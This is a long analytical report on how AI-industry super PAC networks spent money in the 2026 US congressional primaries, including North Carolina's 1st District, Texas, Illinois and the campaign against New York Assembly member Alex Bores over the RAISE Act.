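Buckhout won the primary with 26,624 of 67,376 votes in the official count (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *March 03, 2026 Primary Election Results by Contest*, 2026). Buck finished 3,397 votes behind her. A candidate in North Carolina needs only 30 percent of the vote to avoid a runoff (Hoggard, *Buckhout wins GOP primary, setting up high‑stakes rematch with Rep. Don Davis*, 2026), so she became the nominee that night.

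| | Votes | Share | Campaign receipts by February 11 | Candidate's own loans | Outside money in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Buckhout | 26,624 | 39.5% | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $920,000 |
| Asa Buck | 23,227 | 34.5% | $315,000 | $59,000 | Almost none |
| Bobby Hanig | 10,924 | 16.2% | $345,000 | $150,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Eric Rouse | 3,626 | 5.4% | – | $500,000, partly repaid | – |
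| Ashley-Nicole Russell | 2,975 | 4.4% | $212,000 | $152,000 | $17,000 |

American Mission spent $19.12 for each vote Buckhout received and $7.56 for each person who voted in the Republican primary. The second figure is slightly below the range estimated from statewide turnout. The group spent about $150 for each vote in her margin over Buck.

Many of the people who voted for Buckhout would have done so without the advertisements, so none of these figures is the price of a vote gained. The advertisements could have decided the result by moving 1,699 people from Buck to Buckhout, or about one voter in 40. If they worked only by bringing out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, they needed to bring out twice as many. A half-million-dollar campaign might have had an effect that large, but Ballotpedia found no polls of the race, so there is no measure of where the candidates stood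 before the advertisements started.

In the official count, Buckhout led Buck by only 300 votes among people who voted early in person, 10,869 to 10,569, and by 3,112 among those who voted on election day. Almost her entire margin therefore came from election-day voters, who cast their ballots after up to three weeks of American Mission's advertising, more than early voters had seen.

One would expect that pattern whether the advertisements had worked gradually or had no effect. Early voters tend to have made up their minds already, and a long-serving sheriff has many committed local supporters. Election-day voters may have followed the race less closely and chosen the name they remembered from 2024. Buckhout's campaign and several other groups also advertised during those three weeks, and their effects can't be separated using the vote count.

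### American Mission's share of the outside money

Outside groups spent $45.4 million on the 1st District race through November 17, including $983,000 on the primaries and $44.5 million on the general election, according to PaidForPolitics' *North Carolina's 1st District 2026* (2026), which uses FEC filings. American Mission's $509,067 was 52 percent of the primary spending, which is a fairer comparison than its share of the total, about 1 percent.

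The smaller figure stands up to a simple check. PaidForPolitics lists $920,000 for Buckhout outside the general election, $44,000 against her, $17,000 for Russell, and less than $2,000 for or against Hanig. Those amounts add up to the $983,000, give or take rounding. They leave practically nothing for Buck, who came second without any outside help worth mentioning. (Anyone looking up the race on the FEC's own site may find a different total. As FEC's *Buckhout, Laurie* notes, its figures for outside spending leave out the 24-hour and 48-hour reports, which is where a purchase like this one first appears.)

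American Mission supplied 55 percent of the outside money on Buckhout's side. WHQR named three other groups that advertised in the race. The Thank You For Your Attention To This Matter PAC, named after a phrase Trump likes to use online, got most of its money from Roger Penske, who runs a trucking and auto racing company. The Eastern Carolina Conservatives Fund listed the owner of a local consumer lending company in some of its filings. Each had spent at least $90,000. The third group gave an address in Massachusetts and hadn't yet disclosed its donors.

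WHQR's careful local account of who had paid for the campaign omitted American Mission, the largest outside spender. American Mission had spent more than five times the $90,000 reported for each of the first two groups. The committee's name doesn't indicate its purpose, and by NBC's description, its advertisements didn't either.

No other AI super PAC took part. Transformer's *NC House District 01 Primary* lists American Mission's payment and one other connection to the industry, a $250 donation to Buckhout from a Google employee.

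### Her other advantages

In April, Fox News (2026) wrote that the network's advertising had "put" Buckhout over a crowded field. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) more cautiously counted her as part of the network's "3-for-3" record in Republican primaries that March. Such a record includes every backed candidate who wins, including any who would have won without help. Buckhout had several advantages before American Mission spent anything.

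Buckhout had lent her campaign $2,001,000, nine-tenths of everything it had taken in, according to its pre-primary report to the FEC. Individuals had given her $143,397 by February 11. WHQR's count at the beginning of the month showed that Buck had raised about $255,000 from individuals and Hanig about $244,000.

On February 11, the date of American Mission's payment, Buckhout's campaign had $1,544,249 in the bank, enough to buy the same advertisements three times over. Buck's campaign had $115,114, less than a quarter of their price. Carolina Journal reported that Buckhout began April with about $1.5 million, almost exactly what she had before early voting.

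The best reason to doubt that American Mission's money was decisive is that Buckhout's campaign had already spent more than $800,000 and had chosen to hold back a good deal more. If it had felt threatened by Buck, it could have advertised more heavily without help. Half a million dollars can transform a campaign that has no other way to reach voters, but Buckhout's was not in that position. Even if her campaign had spent nothing after February 11, American Mission would have supplied less than 30 percent of the known money behind her.

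Still, the $2 million was a loan to her campaign, so Buckhout had reason to be careful with it if she hoped to be repaid. By July the campaign had repaid $400,000 of what she lent it. American Mission's advertisements added to what voters saw if she would have kept her savings for the fall anyway. But if she would otherwise have bought advertisements of her own to replace them, the network mainly saved her half a million dollars. The public record doesn't show which she would have done, and she may not have known either.

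She was also better known than her rivals across much of the district. More than 180,000 people had voted for her in November 2024, after a campaign that spent nearly $4.8 million. Before that year's primary, the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC of House Republicans, had run advertisements promoting her (WFAE, 2024). So American Mission was at least the second national group to help her win a nomination.

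The new map reduced this advantage somewhat by adding Craven and Carteret counties on the coast. Buck had been sheriff of Carteret for nearly 20 years, and voters there would have known him far better than Buckhout, who was from Edenton and had run in a different district. The advertising may have mattered most in places like these, but the district-wide totals can't show whether it did.

Endorsements helped Buckhout less than one might expect. Trump had not yet endorsed her, and his endorsement would have mattered most. Her side's advertisements could still remind voters that he had backed her in 2024. The NRCC, the campaign committee of House Republicans, later put her in a program for promising candidates in battleground districts (NRCC, 2026), and by October Trump had endorsed her too.

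Buckhout was probably the favorite before the network began advertising. She was the previous nominee, and her campaign had taken in more than three times as much money as Buck's and Hanig's combined.

Buck's 34.5 percent of the vote shows that Buckhout could have lost, and the 5-point margin was small enough that the advertisements could have decided the race. Fox claims that they did, but the evidence does not establish this.

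### November

The general election went very differently from what the legislature had planned. By October, Inside Elections had moved the race to a toss-up. Peter Francia, a political scientist at East Carolina University, told Roll Call that Buckhout "would probably win" in a normal year, but Trump's falling popularity, high prices and an unpopular war had made this year far from normal. House Speaker Mike Johnson campaigned for her in New Bern on the first day of early voting.

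Buckhout attacked Davis over the border, taxes and crime. Davis ran as a centrist, and his voting record gave that claim some support. In Roll Call's analysis of 2026 votes on which Trump had taken a public position, Davis sided with the president nearly 70 percent of the time, more often than all but one other House Democrat. A Democrat so willing to cross party lines might have been open to a compromise on preemption, so the network could have gained less from replacing Davis with a Republican than from flipping another Democratic seat.

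Two days after the election, Quarshie (2026) reported in *Don Davis wins reelection in redrawn North Carolina seat* that Davis had won. The official count gave Davis 157,485 votes (50.1 percent), Buckhout 146,685 (46.7 percent), and Tom Bailey, a Libertarian, 9,944 (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest*, 2026).

Buckhout would still have lost by 856 votes in 2026 if every Bailey voter had chosen her. Some observers thought Bailey had cost her the seat in 2024, when the Libertarian vote was larger than Davis's margin.

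Buckhout lost by 3.4 points in a district that Trump would have carried by about 12 two years earlier. Republicans also lost seven of the ten North Carolina House districts they held, and their Senate nominee lost by nearly 20 points. Her defeat is therefore weak evidence about her quality as a candidate, or about whether American Mission had helped choose the wrong one.

The network appears to have spent little or nothing on her after the primary. PaidForPolitics counts $22.3 million in outside spending on Buckhout's side in the general election, from 16 groups. The Congressional Leadership Fund alone spent $13.1 million. American Mission isn't among the seven largest spenders, and the other nine groups spent only about $200,000 between them. Any further advertising by American Mission must have fitted within that sum. (A donation to one of the other groups wouldn't appear under the network's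 name in these figures.)

American Mission spent half a million dollars in the primary, more than any other outside spender. That amount would have been about 2 percent of the outside money on Buckhout's side by the fall.

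## March to August 2026: Texas, Illinois and the later primaries

On March 3, the day Buckhout won in North Carolina, Texas Republicans nominated two more of American Mission's candidates. Chris Gober, Elon Musk's lawyer, won in the 10th District, where Representative Michael McCaul was retiring. Jessica Steinmann won in the 8th, which Representative Morgan Luttrell was leaving. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

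Two weeks later Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, had its first results in Illinois, where one of its candidates won and another, Jesse Jackson Jr., lost. He was the network's only losing candidate for months. By early July, CNBC found, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries and two had not yet had theirs. Much of that record is due to which candidates the network picked and how late it sometimes picked them.

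### Texas

Texas holds a runoff when no candidate wins more than half of the primary vote, and Gober and Steinmann both avoided one. Transformer concluded that their races "were never close." Trump had endorsed both of them, which makes this plausible, but the results also reflect any effect the advertising had. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported by The Texas Tribune. Gober might well have won without it, but it is harder to say whether he would have passed 50 percent and avoided a runoff.

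AdImpact put the cost of airing the Gober advertisement at about $372,000, roughly half of what American Mission reported spending on him. Mail, text messages, production and fees could account for the rest.

In two other Texas races, American Mission waited to see who was ahead before spending. Tom Sell, a businessman running for the Lubbock seat of the retiring Jodey Arrington, won 40 percent in the first round, more than twice the share of any opponent. American Mission then spent some $579,000 on advertisements and text messages in the opening weeks of the runoff. Sell won on May 26 by 66 percent to 34, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online log of campaign filings whose publishers oppose the spending.

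Jace Yarbrough, a conservative lawyer, became the nominee in the newly drawn 32nd District when the second-place finisher withdrew from the runoff. American Mission first reported spending on him on March 8, five days after the first round, according to the log. It spent almost $130,000 on Yarbrough, which brought its total for the four Texans to nearly $2 million.

On March 11 the Leading the Future network pledged $500,000 to support Clay Fuller, a Republican who had reached the runoff of a special election in Georgia's 14th District. It eventually spent $686,580, and Fuller won, Transformer reported.

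### Illinois

Think Big first spent about $1.11 million each on two former House members seeking to return, Jackson in the 2nd District and Melissa Bean in the 8th. Both seats were open because the incumbents were running for the Senate. Think Big later added text messages for both candidates and $278,000 of digital advertising for Jackson, bringing its totals to $1.43 million for Jackson and $1.14 million for Bean.

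Bean won her primary. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. With nearly 90 percent of the ballots counted, Miller had 40 percent of the vote, Jackson had 29 percent, and Robert Peters, a state senator whom Bernie Sanders supported, had 12 percent. WTTW News' *Donna Miller Declared Winner in Crowded 2nd Congressional District Democratic Primary* gives these figures.

Jackson's obvious weakness was his criminal conviction. He had held the seat for 17 years when he resigned in 2012 during a federal investigation into his misuse of campaign money. He pleaded guilty the next year, admitted that for years he had "lived off my campaign," and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. Sheridan, Johnson and Freitag, in *Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller wins Illinois' 2nd District*, described the result as voters rejecting a comeback. Advertising can do much more for a candidate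 whom few people have heard of than for one whose name is already familiar partly because of a conviction.

Jackson's side also had less money than Miller's. Affordable Chicago Now, a group linked to the pro-Israel lobby American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), spent nearly $4.4 million for Miller, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. That was three times what Think Big spent on Jackson. Miller didn't face heavy attacks either. The other large outside spender in Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat*, the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, spent its $817,000 against Peters.

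Comparing Jackson with Bean helps a little in weighing these explanations. Both were attempting comebacks, and Think Big initially spent the same amount on each. But another AIPAC-linked group spent $3.9 million for Bean, more than three times Think Big's total for her. Think Big was therefore on the same side as AIPAC-linked groups in the 8th District and opposed them in the 2nd, and the candidate they supported won both times. However, AIPAC-linked groups lost two other House primaries around Chicago that night. Jackson probably lost because of both his record and Miller's advantage in outside money, but the vote count doesn't show how much each contributed.

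Attacks from the rival AI network were not among the causes, although some accounts imply it. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported that Jackson had faced about $1 million in negative spending from Jobs and Democracy, Public First's committee for Democratic races. Jobs and Democracy had reported that spending to the FEC, but by March 7 it had amended every item to zero. Transformer lists no spending against Jackson at all. (Semafor's *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois* credited pro-Israel and pro-AI groups with pushing Miller past Jackson. The AI money that the filings show was on Jackson's side.)

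Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future's network, also did badly in Illinois. It had spent about $10 million attacking Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, in the Senate primary and $2.5 million attacking La Shawn Ford in a House primary, but both won. Leading the Future attacked nobody in Illinois. Alex Bores remained the only candidate its super PACs spent money to defeat, and in every other primary they paid only for positive ads.

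### What the advertisements said

The advertisement for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight," The Texas Tribune reported. Its only reference to technology was a mention of investment in Texas that would help "defeat China." The advertisement for Steinmann said she would "promote and advance American innovation," back law enforcement and make life more affordable. Neither advertisement explicitly mentioned AI.

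Think Big's advertisement for Val Hoyle, a House Democrat from Oregon, could have come from almost any Democratic group. It read, "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down," according to News Times' *'I got crushed'*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story on the advertising. Hoyle won her primary with 78 percent of the vote.

Brown found that the AI and cryptocurrency groups' television advertisements and fliers in Illinois only occasionally alluded to their industries and focused on promises to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. Brown described the two industries' advertising together, so some of Think Big's may have differed. If Think Big's advertisements did fit this pattern, donors to the same network were paying in the same weeks to promote a Republican as Trump's ally and Democrats as his opponents.

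The simplest reason to leave AI out of the ads is that many voters dislike it. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* cited a Pew survey from November 2025 in which nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll from September, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed the technology down. An ad promising to override state AI laws would have put the candidate at odds with that majority. The phrases "American innovation" and "defeat China" convey some of the same message with less risk.

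Voters may also care too little about AI for it to be worth the airtime. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced AI was "a top priority for voters." A 30-second advertisement has room for two or three claims, and a Republican primary voter in Texas probably learns more of what they want to know from the phrase "MAGA warrior" than from a position on preemption.

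Public First's advertising suggests that this second reason matters. The group supports stronger AI safeguards, the popular position in the Gallup poll, so it had less reason to avoid the subject. Yet its advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Republican House member from Utah, quoted Trump's assurance that she "will never let you down." News Times reported that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. The main exception was the Bores race, which both sides had entered because of AI policy.

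The network's super PACs ran these advertisements to help elect candidates who already agreed with them or might come to, and any popular message could serve that purpose. The network left changing voters' minds about AI to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

Critics object that voters can't judge a message properly if they don't know what its sponsor wants. Names like "American Mission" and "Think Big" don't show this. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which supports opponents of corporate influence, told Brown that corporate money was being used to paint "corporate-backed candidates as fearless progressives." Tiffany Muller, who runs End Citizens United, which campaigns for limits on political money, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were spending "because they are expecting a return on that investment."

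Neither Think Big nor Jobs and Democracy answered Brown's request for comment on the Illinois campaign. Leading the Future's leaders are open about their aim when they speak. After the New York primary in June, Josh Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The group has said similar things since its launch, and its super PACs name their donors.

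That is a reasonable defense against the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. Voters see the "MAGA warrior" advertisement, not the explanation given to reporters and people who read campaign filings. Several of the candidates did discuss AI themselves, which helps. In the AI section of her website, Steinmann promised to cut regulations so that the United States could dominate China, and Yarbrough's website listed beating China on AI investment among his priorities. A Texan who looked up either of them could have found out roughly where they stood. Fairshake and the groups linked to AIPAC also advertise on subjects other than their own causes, so the practice is not unique to AI.

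### The expansion from April

In early April the network pledged $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st District, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st and Chris McGowan in Iowa's 4th. The money would pay for broadcast, cable and digital advertisements and mail. Zac Moffatt told Fox News that success in the earlier primaries had "allowed us to expand our footprint."

American Mission's first reports listed $960,428 in spending for Kingston, according to Transformer, and $428,924 for Flint. That left only about $110,000 of the pledge for McGowan. Kingston won outright on May 19. The group's spending for Flint reached about $877,000 by late May, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in the June 2 primary.

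Olszewski blamed the spending for his loss. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times, in the story that News Times carried, adding that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such sums. That may be true, but Trump had endorsed Flint before American Mission spent anything, and advertising would have had to move a very large number of votes to produce a 30-point margin.

The network then moved into Senate primaries, as preemption was far short of the votes it needed in that chamber. American Mission spent $676,000 on Andy Barr in Kentucky, who won on May 19 with 64 percent to Daniel Cameron's 28. It also spent $330,000 on Barry Moore in Alabama's runoff and $286,000 on Kurt Alme in Montana.

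In Louisiana, the network was careful not to oppose a sitting senator. Bill Cassidy, the Republican incumbent, had received $141,000 in direct contributions from donors linked to the AI industry, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. American Mission did not start spending on Julia Letlow, a House member who had run against him, until the runoff in June, after Cassidy had lost in the first round of the primary. It reported $467,000 by June 17 and another $200,000 in the last ten days, which Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* dates to June 18 and 25. Letlow won.

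Think Big returned to Democratic primaries in May. It spent $292,000 on Hoyle, $662,000 on Rob Menendez Jr. in New Jersey and $599,000 on Jimmy Panetta in California. In New York it spent about $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and smaller sums on Joseph Morelle and Yvette Clarke. It also spent about $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a former House member running in Utah's 1st District. All seven candidates won.

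| Candidate | Party | Race | Spent in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | D | Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | D | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million | Won |
| Ben McAdams | D | Utah 1st | $1.13 million | Won |
| Ritchie Torres | D | New York 15th | $1.1 million | Won |
| Jim Kingston | R | Georgia 1st | $960,000 | Won |
| Aaron Flint | R | Montana 1st | $877,000 | Won |
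| Chris Gober | R | Texas 10th | $748,000 | Won |
| Clay Fuller | R | Georgia 14th (special) | $687,000 | Won |
| Andy Barr | R | Kentucky Senate | $676,000 | Won |
| Julia Letlow | R | Louisiana Senate | $667,000 | Won |

These are the ten largest sums the network's super PACs had spent supporting a candidate by the end of June. The four largest all went to Democrats, although the network favored Republicans overall. American Mission spread its money over more candidates.

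By late June, Leading the Future was already paying for primaries later in the summer. On June 24 it reported spending $616,000 for Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st District, and two weeks earlier it had spent $564,000 on Amanda McKinney in Washington's 4th.

The filings omit some of the network's work in state politics. In May it endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Build American AI was to support them with what the group called awareness campaigns, and it does not have to disclose how much it spends on these. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) noted that the network also helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

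### How the network chose its candidates

Kovacevich told Fortune that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win. That is true of the Democrats Leading the Future supported but not of the Republicans. By the end of June, the network had reported spending in support of at least nine Democrats and 17 Republicans running for Congress. Six of the nine Democrats were House members running for re-election, and the other three (Jackson, Bean and McAdams) had served in the House before.

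Of the 17 Republicans, only Jay Obernolte of California was defending his seat. Four were House members running for the Senate, and the other 12 had never served in Congress.

The network hasn't explained this difference, but the two parties gave it different choices. Retirements and new maps had opened many safe Republican seats, and most candidates for them promised to follow Trump, who wanted a single national AI law, so backing a newcomer was fairly low-risk. Democrats disagree more about preemption, and a new Democrat who promised to override state AI laws could have alienated primary voters. A Democrat with a House record was easier to judge. Jackson's defeat may also have made Think Big more cautious, since six of the seven Democrats it began supporting afterward were incumbents.

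Most of the seats were safe for one party. Sell was heavily favored to win in November once he had the nomination, and the winner of Jackson's primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Buckhout's district was one of the exceptions.

Trump often endorsed candidates before the network announced its support, as he did with Flint and McGowan. Gober, Steinmann, Barr and Houston Gaines of Georgia also had his endorsement going into their primaries. In a Republican primary, his endorsement was worth more than half a million dollars of advertising, so the network was mostly adding money to campaigns that already had a bigger advantage. Trump had not endorsed Buckhout or Kingston when the network stepped in, so its money had a better chance of making a difference in their races.

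American Mission also lowered its risk of losing by waiting to spend on Sell, Yarbrough, Fuller, Moore and Letlow until a first round of voting had reduced the field. A candidate who has just won 40 percent against several opponents, as Sell had, needs much less help than one entering a crowded race.

The network also doesn't seem to have fitted its spending closely to each race. Think Big made payments of $555,568 for Jackson and Bean, bought about $556,000 of digital advertising each for Menendez and Panetta, and made a second purchase of $556,000 for McAdams. American Mission paid $556,150 for Feely's airtime. (An agency that kept a 10% commission would have about $500,000 left to spend, a round number, though the filings don't say how the money was divided.) Races in Utah and New Jersey rarely need the same amount of advertising, so this looks like a standard package. That would make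 sense if the network wanted candidates to remember its help and cared less about buying just enough advertising to win.

In April the network announced its support for five House Democrats: Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo, Suhas Subramanyam and Jimmy Gomez. By June 22 its super PACs had reported spending on only one of them, Clarke. Endorsing a safe incumbent costs nothing and still adds to the list of members on good terms with the group.

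By early July the network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $9.3 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. That 44 to 56 percent split was much more even than the one in its totals for the whole election. The network also spent $8 million against a Democrat, Bores, so "bipartisan" fits its supportive spending better than its opposition spending.

Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than to win over unsympathetic candidates. That fits Steinmann and Yarbrough, who had published views close to the network's, but fits Buckhout less well because she had told voters almost nothing about AI.

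### Public First's candidates

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. The remaining $29.4 million went to all other races. Outside New York, the two networks rarely opposed each other.

After the March 3 primaries, Transformer argued that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own," while Public First was giving up easy victories to spend where its money might decide the result. All three of Public First's Texas candidates went to runoffs, and its North Carolina candidate won only narrowly.

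That candidate was Valerie Foushee, a Democratic House member whom Nida Allam was challenging from the left in the 4th District. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million on Foushee, more than three times what American Mission spent on Buckhout, whose primary was the same day. INDY Week reported that the group became the largest outside spender in the race through a series of purchases in the last week. Foushee's own campaign had spent $457,000 and Allam's had spent $354,000.

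Foushee had recently become co-chair of the House Democrats' new commission on AI, so Public First was helping to protect a member who was directly involved in shaping her party's AI policy. Few of the newcomers Leading the Future backed could have that kind of role soon. The race was also close enough that $1.62 million could have decided it, but Foushee had other outside help, and several national progressive groups backed Allam.

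Public First had spent much more on the three Texans by the time they won their runoffs on May 26. Defending Our Values, its committee for Republican races, had spent $1.49 million supporting Carlos De La Cruz, who won with 58 percent of the vote. It also spent $610,000 supporting Alex Mealer and $98,000 opposing Briscoe Cain, whom she beat 69 percent to 31. Colin Allred, a Democrat who had $400,000 in support from Jobs and Democracy, won 55 percent against Representative Julie Johnson. Only Allred's race was close, so the difference in strategy was smaller by May than it had looked in March.

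The two networks' candidates didn't always differ on policy. Allred wanted a federal framework that would leave state AI laws in force, which is Public First's position. But Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to turn Trump's framework for AI legislation into law. That framework urges Congress to override state laws it considers unduly burdensome. American Mission could just as easily have supported a candidate with those views. Public First told Transformer that Mealer and Allred had expressed "strong views" on AI in private, but voters had no way to check that claim.

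In Utah, Public First spent more than $950,000 on Maloy and said it valued her work on AI regulation. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, pointed out that she had succeeded Chris Stewart, one of Public First's founders, in the House, and wondered whether Stewart was "still really controlling that seat." Lyman offered no evidence of that, but a personal connection could explain Public First's support for her just as well as her record on AI does.

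Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a House member and the strong favorite, in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 to support him in May, according to Transformer. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows another $220,617 in early June. The two networks disagreed about whether states should be free to regulate AI, so Hern could not satisfy both on that issue as a senator, but both apparently preferred to have helped the likely winner.

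## The campaign against Alex Bores in Manhattan, to June 2026

Alex Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat in the primaries. A Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, he ran for the 12th Congressional District, which covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, was retiring. Democrats outnumber Republicans in the district by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). The June 23 primary would therefore almost certainly decide who replaced Nadler.

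The network's Think Big committee spent about $8.16 million against Bores. That was close to 30 percent of the $27.4 million the network put into primaries, and nearly six times what it had spent on any other candidate by then. Bores lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the AI law that made Bores a target.

### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores was 35 and had grown up in Manhattan. He worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analytics company with many government contracts, and later earned a master's degree in computer science and worked at startups. He won his Assembly seat in 2022 after a primary decided by fewer than 500 votes, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). In 2024 he began working on AI because he thought Congress was unlikely to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into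 law. He revised his AI bill repeatedly after talking to people in the industry, and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The legislature passed it by wide margins in June 2025 as the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act.

The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train "frontier" models, the largest AI systems. It aimed to prevent "critical harm," which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

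Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it on the condition that legislators rewrite it, which they agreed to do. She signed the new version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

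| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Release of dangerous models | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
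| Size of the harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest change was the removal of the ban. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, but it must explain how it handles catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for ignoring its own framework. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The original bill required a company to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the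 theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The new law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Regulators gained something in exchange. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must register with it and help pay for it. The law firm comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that New York remained stricter than California on some points. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, for example. (Cooley also lists annual audits and protection for whistleblowers among the provisions that the amendments removed, but neither was in the bill the legislature passed.)

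Bores called the RAISE Act the strongest AI safety law in the country, while The New Republic called it "comparatively weak." Both descriptions are defensible because very few states have such a law.

### Why the network chose him

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, when Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto called the bill a clear example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025).

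The patchwork argument was much weaker after the amendments, because a company that already followed California's law would have little more to do in New York. The network eventually supported the final version. Yet more than half of its spending against Bores came after May 22, eight weeks after Hochul signed that version. By then, the network must have been less concerned about the law than about what Bores might do in Congress or the lesson other politicians would draw from his defeat.

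Vlasto said the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem, meaning people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Bores wrote that the network wanted to make an example of him. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, agreed and said the real goal was to scare other legislators.

Manhattan was a good place to do that because many journalists live and work there. Targeting Bores was also fairly low-risk, since he was one of eight candidates in the primary, and most candidates in a field that size lose whether or not anyone attacks them. An unnamed person familiar with AI political spending described the approach as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory."

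### The attack on his work at Palantir

In December, the narrator of Think Big's first advertisement warned over ominous music that the RAISE Act would crush innovation and eliminate jobs in New York. Think Big reported the spending on December 10, nine days before Hochul signed the bill and more than six months before the primary, so the advertisement may have been meant partly for her. The network also tried to link Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, who had been a major funder of effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its members worry about AI. Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul that some effective altruists attended.

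Bores had predicted that the network would avoid AI in its advertisements, because polls showed that most people wanted rules for it. The first advertisement did address AI, but the second was about U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a Palantir customer. The second appeared in late January, and Think Big spent $326,000 on it, nearly three times as much as on the first, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

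The narrator said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE." Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* also quotes the line "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" from the advertisement. Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher had gone there to join the protests. Vlasto said openly that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was most effective.

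The claim was misleading at best. Bores worked for Palantir while it held an ICE contract, and for nearly a year and a half he helped lead the company's partnerships with the federal government. But he said he never worked on the ICE contract, and City & State's account cites no evidence that he did. He did work on a contract with the Justice Department, and said he had declined to include immigration work in it. His lawyers demanded in a letter that Think Big stop making "false and defamatory statements." The network kept running the advertisement and challenged him to disclose all of his work and pay at Palantir.

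Bores also said he had quit over the ICE work. That is harder to judge, because the controversy had begun well before he left.

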